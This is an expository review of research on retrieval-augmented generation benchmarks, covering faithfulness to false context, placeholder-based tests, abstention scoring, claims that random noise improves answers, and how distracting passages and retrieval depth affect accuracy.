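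The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to the dispute. FaithEval lists the true answer among the options, so a model can select it, while RGB requires the model to recall it. FaithEval's falsehoods contradict elementary science, while RGB's concern facts such as who won a prize. A model may be less certain of those facts, which would make them easier for a false passage to override. So the results do not show that GPT-4o relies on documents less than ChatGPT did.

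*HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for unsupported output, explains that FaithEval is difficult for current models because their developers have mainly worked on factual accuracy, while the test requires answers that agree with the context even when it is false. A low score may therefore result from training that many users would want, but it is still a defect when the model has been told to use only the context. The model could be both accurate and faithful to the context by answering that, according to the text, the branch floats because wood is magnetic, but that this is false. An automatic scorer that looks for the planted answer would accept this reply, but a user who asked for only the exact answer might not.

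*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) still uses FaithEval, in a test of more than 120 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It averages FaithEval with six other tests to produce a hallucination score, on which GPT-5 came first with 83.9 out of 100. Two of the other six, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, grade answers against the facts. The average therefore combines credit for being right with credit for following the context, so it doesn't show what a model does when the two conflict.

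A prompt may also contain both the true and the false passage. Ming and colleagues tell the model to answer "conflict" in this case, which does not require knowing which passage is right. GPT-4o gave this answer in 93.2% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 94.4%, while Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged under 6%.

However, when Ming and colleagues added the extra instruction to ordinary prompts with no conflict, Claude's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A benchmark made up only of conflicting passages would not measure this drop.

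### Replacing facts with placeholders

Parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training, is a problem for both RGB and FaithEval. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the answer from one run to the next, which is a more durable safeguard than using recent news.

Tan and colleagues begin with facts in three parts, such as (2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, winner, Annie Ernaux). A program replaces the last part with a placeholder. A language model then writes a document containing the placeholder and suggests values of the same type to fill it. Before each run, the program inserts one of these values in the document and updates the answer key to match. In one run the prize might go to Han Kang and in the next to Kazuo Ishiguro. A model that answers "Annie Ernaux" from memory scores nothing in either. They run each question with three values and average the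 results. The benchmark has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese.

They add three levels of noise. Weak noise is about unrelated subjects. Moderate noise gives the same kind of fact about a similar subject, like the report on Gurnah. Hard noise is a general statement that conflicts with the specific case in the question. The standard prompt has up to four weak, four moderate and one hard noise document.

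These are the English results for some of the models tested in 2025. "Filtering" means finding one fact among the noise, "combination" means collecting facts from several places, and "reasoning" means drawing a conclusion that no document states.

| Model | Overall | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 84.89 | 94.89 | 85.32 | 76.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.96 | 93.18 | 82.13 | 76.51 |
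| Gemma 3 27B | 79.18 | 92.03 | 78.00 | 71.33 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning mode | 79.09 | 91.01 | 78.01 | 71.78 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning mode | 65.38 | 84.76 | 61.12 | 58.47 |
| GPT-4o | 60.89 | 81.62 | 60.69 | 44.83 |

Strong models could thus find a fact among noise even when they couldn't recall it from memory. They lost most of their points on the other two tasks. Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering, added about 14 points overall. Tan and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode tended to pick misleading answers uncritically. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the date on which Mozart performed the Turkish March, and gave the date from a noise document about a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin.

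Harder noise lowered a small model's score more than a large one's. In a separate experiment on the Chinese filtering questions, Tan and colleagues kept the number of noise documents at five and changed only their difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.33% when all five were weak and 80.83% when one was weak, three were moderate and one was hard. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times larger, fell from 95.58% to 92.92%. A test with only weak noise would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

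GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect the scoring method. The main measure checks for key words from the reference answer, and Tan and colleagues observe that GPT-4 models often shorten a full date to the month and year. Some small models scored higher by copying the text word for word.

Changing the values also showed that results on individual questions are unstable. For roughly 30% of the questions, Qwen2.5 models got some of the values right and others wrong, although the question and the rest of the document stayed the same. A benchmark that uses only one value per question would record each of these questions as either a success or a failure.

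Placeholders prevent a model from scoring by memory, but what it remembers can still affect its score. The subjects come from popular Wikipedia topics, so an inserted value can contradict something the model knows. If the model gives the true answer instead, PRGB marks it wrong. PRGB therefore grades faithfulness to the documents here, as FaithEval does, even though Tan and colleagues present the method as a way to separate the model's own knowledge from what the documents supply. Invented people and prizes would avoid the conflict, but the documents would look less like real ones.

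### How to score an abstention

PRGB deliberately omits RGB's test in which models are told to decline with a set phrase. Tan and colleagues object that this test favours models that are good at following instructions, whether or not they are good at judging documents. Ming and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is smaller with better models and shorter phrases.

In the unanswerable task, a language model rewrote passages to remove the answer, and models were instructed to reply with the single word "unknown". Under strict matching, which accepts only that word, GPT-4o scored 59.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.1%. Looser matching, which also accepts phrases such as "no information", added less than one point to either score but raised Phi-3-medium's from 7.4% to 25.3%. The looser list includes the word "not", so a reply that gives an answer, such as "Gurnah did not win in 2022; Han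 Kang did", would count as an abstention. Strict matching probably undercounts the weaker models' abstentions, and loose matching may overcount them.

An abstention rate means little by itself, even with a lenient scorer, because a strict enough instruction can make a model decline every question, including those its passages answer. Joren and colleagues therefore sort replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers (which they call hallucinations), and report them separately for sufficient and insufficient context. They use a language model as judge when simple string matching finds no clear match. String matching alone would have marked "August 13, 1896" wrong because the reference was "13 August 1896".

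On 115 difficult questions that people had labelled, the shares were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
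| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient context, so each reply shifts a model's rates by about two percentage points. Still, the three models abstained at fairly similar rates but differed considerably in how often they were wrong. GPT-4o was wrong far less often than the others, partly because it gave more correct answers that the passages did not fully support. Joren and colleagues count these 12 answers as correct, while FaithEval or RGB would count them all as failures to abstain. On larger datasets, too, models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, some from guessing between two options, and some from passages that supplied one missing step.

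Adding passages made all three models abstain less. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where declining without a source is sensible. Some of this fall is desirable, since a model that now has the answer should give it. The fall is harmful when models give wrong answers because the passages are insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context, even context without the answer, may make a model more confident.

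Joren and colleagues tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Afterwards, the model abstained less often on Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts. Its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 1.2% when they chose the answers to replace at random, and to 2.2% when they chose them from questions with insufficient context.

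They had more success with a separate program that filters the model's answers. It combines the model's estimate of its confidence with a label for whether the context is sufficient, and withholds an answer if the combined score is below a chosen threshold. The share of correct answers among those shown rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The threshold can differ between uses, so a medical service might withhold far more answers than a quiz game.

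## Does adding random or garbled text improve answers?

Most benchmarks add useless passages to see how far accuracy falls, but in 2024 Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding enough random Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised accuracy by as much as 35%. Strings of random words had a similar effect. If this held in general, builders of RAG systems would have a reason to add random text to their prompts. Later experiments have traced much of the effect to the way the original test restricted the models' replies, although a few small gains remain unexplained.

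### Random passages beside the gold passage

Cuconasu and colleagues tested four small open models: Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. To save memory, they stored the parameters at 4-bit precision, which rounds each one to one of 16 levels. The software always chose the most probable next token and stopped after 15 tokens. They instructed each model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained an answer. They counted a reply as correct if it contained one of the reference answers.

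In the first experiment, each of 10,000 prompts contained the gold passage and a varying number of other passages. These are the results, in per cent, with the gold passage next to the question:

| Model | Gold only | 1 random | 4 random | 8 random | 8 distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 37.5 |
| MPT | 21.5 | 21.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 19.4 |
| Phi-2 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 43.1 | 42.6 | 34.2 |
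| Falcon | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 24.2 |

Only MPT improved much, with accuracy rising by about eight points, a 36% increase from a low starting value. Llama 2's accuracy fell by nearly eight points with one random passage, then recovered as the researchers added more. Its best score, with 14 random passages, was 2.2 points above its score with the gold passage alone. Phi-2 gained at most 1.8 points, and Falcon lost accuracy at every number of random passages tested.

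The position of the gold passage mattered more than any of these gains. With the gold passage farthest from the question, four random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 31.1%. MPT was again the exception, reaching 30.4% with the gold passage in the far position and eight random passages, but it scored only 15.7% when the gold passage was in the middle of them.

Distracting passages did more harm than random ones in all four models. A single distracting passage next to the gold one lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 14 points. Distracting passages from a second retriever, ADORE, which was trained on hard negatives, lowered it slightly more. So distracting passages are worse than random ones whether or not random ones help.

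### Where the 35% comes from

The 35% comes from a second experiment, in which the prompt contained whatever the search returned, with or without the answer. The researchers placed random passages before the retrieved ones and tested Llama 2 on 2,889 questions. With four retrieved passages it answered 18.66% of them correctly, and with 15 random passages added it answered 25.30%:

(25.30 − 18.66) / 18.66 ≈ 0.36

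The paper gives this as 35%. It is a relative gain on a low base, and the absolute gain is 6.6 percentage points.

Some other results in the paper show larger gains. When a keyword search called BM25 supplied the four passages, adding random text raised accuracy from 20.28% to 29.28%, a relative gain of 44%. With the original retriever, adding 15 Reddit posts raised accuracy to 27.86%, and adding 15 sentences made of random words raised it to 26.34%. The random-word sentences contain no facts, so the improvement they produced cannot have come from information in the added text.

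Adding only a few random passages could still lower accuracy. With one retrieved passage, adding one random passage lowered accuracy from 16.20% to 13.08%, and accuracy did not exceed 16.20% until the prompt had eight random passages. Cuconasu and colleagues recommended retrieving three to five passages and then filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

Llama 2's baseline accuracy was only 18.66%, even though at least one of the four retrieved passages contained the answer string for 47.84% of the questions. Distracting passages can explain part of this gap, but the model also failed on more than 40% of questions when the gold passage was the only one in the prompt. When asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, it answered "Han Solo", but with random passages added, it correctly answered "Lando Calrissian".

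Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. Previous research had linked very concentrated (low-entropy) attention to degenerate output, and they found that adding random passages tripled the entropy. However, entropy tends to rise whenever attention spreads over more text, whether or not the answers improve. The researchers themselves say the measurement is not conclusive.

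### A reproduction with fewer restrictions

Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiments for the SIGIR conference on information retrieval in July 2026 and found nearly the same effects in the original setup. Llama 2's score rose from 56.47% with the gold passage alone to 58.71% with 14 random passages. In the experiment that produced the 35% figure, its score rose from 18.73% to 26.13%.

MPT also improved again, but the size of its gain is unclear because the paper gives two scores, 21.65% and 18.13%, for what should be the same gold-only prompt. MPT's best score with random passages next to the question's gold passage was 26.81%, a gain of either about five points or almost nine.

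The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time, beginning with numerical precision. At 16 bits instead of four, Llama 2 scored 60.89% with the gold passage alone. Its score was lower with every number of random passages they tried, and was 53.58% with 14. Random passages still raised MPT's score, from 17.49% to 28.05%. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the improvement persists at higher precision, but their figures support this only for MPT.

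Adding random passages lowered the scores of three newer models given the original prompt. With 14 random passages, Mistral 7B fell from 75.86% to 72.37%, Falcon3 from 71.26% to 68.62%, and Qwen2.5 from 59.55% to 52.27%. But Llama 3 rose from 14.62% with the gold passage alone to 68.72% with 12 random passages, a far larger gain than any in the original study.

Llama 3's low starting score came largely from placeholder output. In 73.6% of its replies, it produced a row of underscores followed by words apparently copied from the instruction, such as "(extract max 5 tokens)". Of these replies, 98.5% were wrong. Judging from these figures, about half of its other replies were correct. The model copied the instruction less often with twelve random passages, possibly because they put roughly 1,200 words between the instruction and the place for the answer. The experiment did not test this explanation.

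The original prompt had no chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Chat models are trained with these markers and can behave oddly without them. Mazuryk and colleagues added the template, then raised the reply limit from 15 to 100 tokens, and finally removed the five-token request and the "NO-RES" option from the instruction. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the gold passage is next to the question. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

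| Setting | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15 tokens | 60.91 | 61.03 | 14.62 | 67.93 |
| Chat template added | 9.10 | 22.87 | 67.53 | 35.15 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.67 | 68.93 | 77.74 | 80.77 |
| Instruction changed | 81.31 | 78.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |

In the second row, random passages more than double Llama 2's accuracy and cut Llama 3's roughly in half. Much of this difference came from the 15-token limit on replies. With a chat template, the models tended to start with a full sentence. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model began "The answer can be found in Document", followed by the document's number, and ran out of tokens before reaching "Spanish". For Llama 3, truncated replies made up 46.0% of the errors with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages.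 A limit on reply length can therefore make noise appear to help or hurt accuracy.

With 100 tokens, Llama 3's score barely changed, but Llama 2 still gained 14 points from the random passages, probably because of the abstention option. Just over half of Llama 2's replies marked wrong on gold-only prompts included "NO-RES", although the passage had the answer. Some also attempted an answer. When asked who the yellow rose of Texas was named after, a model replied "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The scorer rejected this reply, although the passage says that Emily Morgan was another name for Emily D. West, the reference answer.

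Once the researchers changed the instruction, random passages no longer helped either model. Adding 14 random passages also lowered the scores of Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Fixing the instruction raised Llama 2's gold-only accuracy by about 20 points, to 81.31%. That gain was roughly nine times what Llama 2 had gained from random passages in the original experiment.

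Only Qwen2.5 still improved with random passages under the second revised instruction, which asked for a short answer based on the context and allowed the reply "Unsure about answer". Its score rose from 76.13% with the gold passage alone to 78.35% with 14 random passages added. Llama 2 fell by five points, and the other three models lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points. Qwen2.5 may have abstained less often when the prompt was longer, since Joren and colleagues found that adding passages makes models abstain less, but this is a guess without a count of its abstentions.

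In their reproduction, Mazuryk and colleagues used the revised prompts only with a gold passage next to the question, not with retrieved passages, where the 35% gain arose. They also did not run MPT with the revised prompts, although it had the most persistent gain. The evidence that output faults caused the 35% gain is therefore indirect, but it is fairly strong, because the experiment that produced the gain used the same version of Llama 2, the same instruction and the same 15-token limit. Dropping the abstention option is fair only when every prompt contains the answer. In a test with retrieved passages, which may lack the answer, it would push the model to guess.

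### Garbled sentences in a multiple-choice test

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest remaining evidence that noise can help. It introduces NoiserBench, a benchmark in which the model chooses from four options: the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". This format avoids some of the problems of scoring free-text replies.

Wu and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of noise and call three of them beneficial:

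| Their name | What it is | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Off-topic passages | Beneficial |
| Datatype | Text mixed with links or code | Beneficial |
| Illegal sentence | Random words strung together | Beneficial |
| Counterfactual | False passages | Harmful |
| Supportive | Distracting passages | Harmful |
| Orthographic | Spelling errors | Harmful |
| Prior | A false assumption in the question itself | Harmful |

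The main results cover two models and seven sets of questions, with the gold passage in the middle of the other passages. Adding garbled sentences raised Llama 3 8B's average by 3.32 points, from 86.57% to 89.89%, and Qwen2 7B's by 1.65 points, from 86.46% to 88.11%. Llama 3 improved on six of the seven sets and Qwen2 on five. Both gained most on 2WikiMQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The difference was statistically significant for both models.

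These gains are small, but they come from models that already answered most questions correctly. They also appeared with the gold passage in the middle, where random passages hurt Llama 2 in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment. Broken output when the models were given only the gold passage is therefore a less obvious explanation for these gains than it was for Llama 3's in the reproduction.

Wu and colleagues ran eight models on the 300 English questions from RGB. Adding garbled sentences raised the average score by 7.50 points, from 72.21% to 79.71%. Most of this increase came from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.33% to 72.33%. No other model gained more than four points. Without Llama2-13B, the average gain is about 2.4 points, or seven questions out of 300.

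Llama2-13B's starting score of 29.33% is suspiciously low, since the passage contained the answer and guessing among four options would give 25%. Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, scored 80.33% with the same passages. The simplest explanation is that Llama2-13B had trouble giving its choice in the required form, and that the garbled sentences somehow reduced the problem. Wu and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of its errors that could confirm this.

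The other seven models all improved, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, so Llama2-13B does not account for the whole effect. But the improvement was less consistent in another experiment, where the researchers added garbled sentences to prompts that also had spelling errors. At an error ratio of 0.6, the average gain over all eight models was still nearly eight points. Without Llama2-13B it was 0.3 points, and four of the remaining seven models did slightly worse.

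The evidence for the two other kinds of "beneficial" noise is weaker. Off-topic passages, the closest match to the random passages in the earlier experiments, raised the average by 2.16 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.14 for Qwen2. But on RGB, they lowered the eight-model average from 72.20% to 62.30%. Vicuna-13B lost the most, 28 points, while the smaller Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B gained slightly. Differences in training therefore probably matter more than size here, although Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models ignore irrelevant text better.

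Datatype noise raised the RGB average to 78.08%. ChatGPT created this noise by inserting links or code into supporting text while keeping the key information about the answer. The noisy passages could therefore repeat the evidence, which may help even without the noise.

Wu and colleagues propose that beneficial noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence in the gold passage. To check the first two ideas, they manually compared replies with and without noise for 100 examples from each of seven datasets. On average, the reasoning was clearer with noise in 37 of every 100 pairs and clearer without it in 31. The answer format was more standard with noise in 26 and more standard without it in 23. They judged the remaining pairs to be similar.

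These margins are narrow. If the 700 comparisons were independent, the difference in reasoning would be about 1.9 standard deviations from an even split and the difference in format about 1.1, both below the usual significance threshold of about two. The paper also doesn't mention hiding from the reviewers which replies came from the noisy prompts. If the format explanation is right, NoiserBench's result would be more like the one in the reproduction, because the noise would change how the model writes its answer more than how well it reads.

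To test the third idea, the researchers measured uncertainty in four models and found that it generally fell when they added either garbled text or links and code. They also measured attention to each passage and found that the gold passage got the largest share when the others were garbled, but not when they were false. This shows that garbled passages draw less attention away from the gold passage than false ones do, but not that adding garbled passages is better than adding none.

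Garbled sentences had their largest effect in prompts that also contained false passages, where the average gain exceeded ten points. In the attention analysis, the noisy prompts always contained five passages. If the prompts with false passages did too, the garbled sentences replaced some of the false ones, and having less false text would be expected to raise accuracy even if garbled text had no benefit of its own.

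### Noise at every level of similarity

*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim with longer answers. The main experiment used Mistral 7B and ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions, each of which may have several correct short answers. The prompt asked for a concise answer with citations and warned that some search results might be irrelevant. The score was the average share of a question's short answers that appeared in the reply.

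For each question, the researchers ranked the whole Wikipedia collection by similarity and divided it into ten equal groups. They then added five random passages from one of the groups to five gold passages. The gold passages alone gave a score of 50.67%, and adding noise from any of the groups lowered it to between 39.7% and 43.5%. When the researchers started with five retrieved passages instead, noise from any group lowered the score from 37.57% to between 29.8% and 35.3%.

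In a second test, however, Leto and colleagues added passages ranked around fifth to tenth, and separately passages ranked 95th to 100th. Mistral scored 49.91% and 49.24%, respectively, about one point below its gold-only score and within the margin of error. It would be surprising if passages close to the topic lowered scores by about one point while unrelated passages lowered them by seven to eleven, because in the other experiments passages close to the topic mostly did more harm.

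One possible reason is that the noisy runs probably used about 100 questions, while the gold-only score came from the full set of 948. Apart from rounding, all 20 published scores with noise from the ten groups are multiples of one sixtieth of a percentage point. An average over 100 questions with up to six short answers each would produce this pattern, but an average over 948 questions almost certainly would not. If the questions in the noisy runs were harder than average, the noise did not cause all of the drop. With about 100 questions, the margin of error would also be about three times as large as for the full set.

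The order of the passages matters too. Leto and colleagues' main description places the noise after the gold passages, between the evidence and the question, but one line in the appendix places it first. Cuconasu and colleagues had also found a large loss for Llama 2 when noise separated the gold passage from the question, while their gains for that model came with the gold passage next to the question. Leto and colleagues also generated replies at a temperature of 1, which adds considerable randomness, so some answers would differ between runs of the same prompt. Their results count against the idea that random passages help in general, but they do not directly test the arrangement that produced Llama 2's gains.

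### When extra text helps, does nothing or hurts

The largest gains came from prompts that worked badly without the noise. Llama 3 was producing placeholders, Llama 2 was refusing to answer, and Llama2-13B was close to guessing. Models that already answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly usually gained less than four points, and small losses were also common. A gain of that size may be real, as the consistent improvements in NoiserBench suggest, but small changes to the prompt can have a larger effect.

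Whether added text helps can depend on where it is placed. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), which studied mathematics problems rather than retrieval, found that meaningless tokens improved scores only when they were placed between the system prompt (the general instructions) and the question. When the tokens were at the end of the prompt, the model repeated them and its accuracy fell to zero.

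Random text is most likely to be harmless when the evidence is in the prompt and nothing competes with it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this with an artificial task that surrounded one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", with random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. Liu measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct number, so refusals and truncated replies could not affect the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored between 96% and 100% with up to 32,000 tokens of this filler. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

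This is good evidence that filler can be neutral, but it cannot show whether filler sometimes helps, because accuracy was already near its maximum. The models were small and the task required no reasoning. One model, OLMo-2-1B, still fell to 91% with only 2,048 tokens. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the effect depended on the type of filler. About 4,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

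Researchers disagree about whether length itself lowers performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but left its positions in the prompt. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu repeated the masking in the secret-code task, and the score fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower the score when the model could see it. Masking leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, which models do not encounter in training, so the drop it causes is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary filler, at least when the task is to find a fact in the text.

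Random passages do the most harm when nothing else in the prompt contains the answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions that it could answer without retrieved text, each with a single passage that their retriever had found for another question. The model abstained on 97.6% of them and answered only 1.7% correctly. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still answered 89.4% correctly and abstained on 3.8%.

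Yeh and Li found that in prompts with several passages, one relevant passage was enough to limit the effect of added noise on the model's internal state. This fits the small losses in the reproduction, where every prompt contained the gold passage. A real search may not retrieve that passage. In the experiment behind the 35%, more than half of the prompts with four retrieved passages did not contain the answer string, and random passages could not supply it. Adding random passages to such a prompt may make a current chat model abstain even when it could answer correctly without the passages.

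## When do on-topic passages without the answer mislead a model?

On-topic passages often contain something that could pass for an answer, which random text seldom does. The report on Abdulrazak Gurnah's 2021 prize is true and names a novelist, the right prize and the right academy, but it covers a different year from the question. A model that ignores the year may wrongly give Gurnah's name as the answer.

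Amiraz and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, when the Japanese animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The prompt included the gold passage, which gives the correct answer, April 2005. It also included a passage from the same Wikipedia article that gives 29 September 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by the company Funimation started on the channel. The model answered with the 2007 date.

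### A wrong candidate of the right type

A passage that contains a plausible wrong answer can mislead people as well as models. For the dataset in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), crowdworkers wrote questions that a paragraph could not answer and marked a plausible wrong answer in it. When the reading systems of the time answered such a question anyway, 49% to 55% of their replies matched the marked phrase exactly. When human readers did so, 46% of their replies matched.

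Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for a cause inside five open models. From the units that carry out attention, called heads, they selected those that attend to the answer when the prompt contains it. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", these heads attended strongly to a city such as Madrid, even when the sentence around it had nothing to do with capitals, but only a little to unrelated text.

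Attention to a wrong candidate does not always lead to a wrong answer. In the paper's main example, putting "The capital of France is Paris" before the question raised the model's raw score for "Berlin", probably because the sentence demonstrates the task. The score for "Paris" may have risen too, so "Berlin" did not necessarily become more probable. The example is also easy, since the sentence plainly names another country. By contrast, the *One Piece* passage has the right series and channel, and only the word "first" in the question rules it out.

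### A measure of distraction

To measure how distracting a passage p is for a question q, Amiraz and colleagues put only that passage in the prompt. They tell the model to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it does not contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The software reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model does not have to generate a reply. Suppose a model assigns that token a probability of 0.99 after the passage on the Millennium Falcon and 0.15 after the report on Gurnah. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives distracting effects of 0.01 and 0.85. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage weakly distracting if its effect is below 0.2 and hard if it is above 0.8.

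The formula doesn't account for what the model would say instead of abstaining. If the model would answer "Annie Ernaux" from memory with the Gurnah report in the prompt, the report still gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that memory should affect all those passages about equally. But their cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 are the same for every question, including those whose answers a model knows well. The score also depends on whether the model follows the instruction to abstain. Most passages scored near 1 with Falcon-3-3B because it often failed to abstain, whatever the passage contained.

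Still, the score predicts harm when the gold passage is present. For four of the models, the table gives the accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, in per cent, and the points each model lost with a distractor beside it, averaged over both orders of the two passages:

| Model | Accuracy, gold only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
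| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. A weak distractor also adds text, so the gap between the last two columns, about five to eight points, better estimates the harm from distraction itself. Cuconasu and colleagues reported larger losses in *The Power of Noise*, but with older models and a stricter prompt.

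### Finding hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found distracting passages most effectively by running an ordinary search, reranking the results, and taking the highest-ranked passage without the answer. Lower-ranked passages distracted less, and reranking made the unhelpful passages near the top more distracting. This suggests that a passage has a good chance of misleading the generator if both the search and the reranker rank it highly even though it lacks the answer.

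They also altered the search by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's:

vector(q) − λ · vector(a)

For the Nobel question, this moves the search away from Ernaux and towards other laureates. The researchers used λ = 1 because the results drifted off topic with λ = 2 and were almost the same as in a normal search with λ = 0.5.

Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage. The first covers a related topic, like the report on Gurnah. The second describes a hypothetical situation with a different answer. The third denies a wrong answer ("Contrary to a common belief, Han Kang did not win in 2022"), and the fourth suggests one with a disclaimer ("Han Kang may have won in 2022"). On average, the fourth kind distracted Llama-3.1-8B most and the first kind least, so linking a candidate answer to the exact question seems to matter more than being on topic. But the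 fourth kind is close to a false passage, and the researchers' filter removed passages that contained or implied the correct answer, not those that suggested a wrong one.

For about 48% of the questions, one of the other methods found a more distracting passage than reranked search did, so a benchmark that uses only search results will miss many of the hardest cases.

### How far models agree

The passages ranked in a similar order across the seven models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that how distracting a passage is depends mainly on the passage itself. However, models with similar rankings can still differ greatly on a particular passage. One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). A generated passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scored 1.00 with Qwen-2.5-3B and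 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B.

Larger models were generally harder to distract, but not always. A passage about the origin of "Roses are red" had a distraction score of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.09 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. If a benchmark's builders select passages that distract one model, the test will probably be hardest for that model.

### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, and a second used reranked ones. In the third, half of the prompts had one relevant passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had only distractors. The target output was always the correct answer.

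Training on hard distractors gave the best overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, with a lead of up to 7.6 points. Most of the gain came from prompts without a relevant passage. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 54.1% of these correctly after training on hard distractors, compared with 36.9% after training on ordinary search results. Since these prompts contained no evidence, the model must have been guessing or using knowledge stored in its weights. Such answers would count as failures in RGB's abstention test.

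Hard training also had an advantage in this test, because a third of the test prompts were built the same way as the hard training set. With ordinary search results, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on all four datasets after hard training than after ordinary training. On Natural Questions, for example, it scored 51.8% instead of 54.9%.

### Number: more passages, better retrievers

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them has the answer, but it also brings in more distractors. Let R(k) be the share of questions for which the top k passages include the answer. Let u(k) be the model's accuracy on those questions and m(k) its accuracy on the rest. Then

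accuracy(k) = R(k) · u(k) + (1 − R(k)) · m(k)

Suppose that going from 10 to 40 passages raises the share of questions for which the search finds the answer (R) from 0.80 to 0.90, but lowers the model's accuracy on those questions (u) from 0.75 to 0.65. Its accuracy on the remaining questions (m) stays at 0.10. Overall accuracy then falls from 62% to 59.5%, even though the search finds more of the answers.

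In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. With e5, a strong neural retriever, accuracy on Natural Questions rose at first as passages were added, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, a keyword search method, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. The top 40 passages included the answer for 90% of questions with e5 and 73% with BM25. BM25's steadier curve could mean that its distractors are weaker, or that it was still retrieving answers to more questions at depths where e5 had already retrieved most of them.

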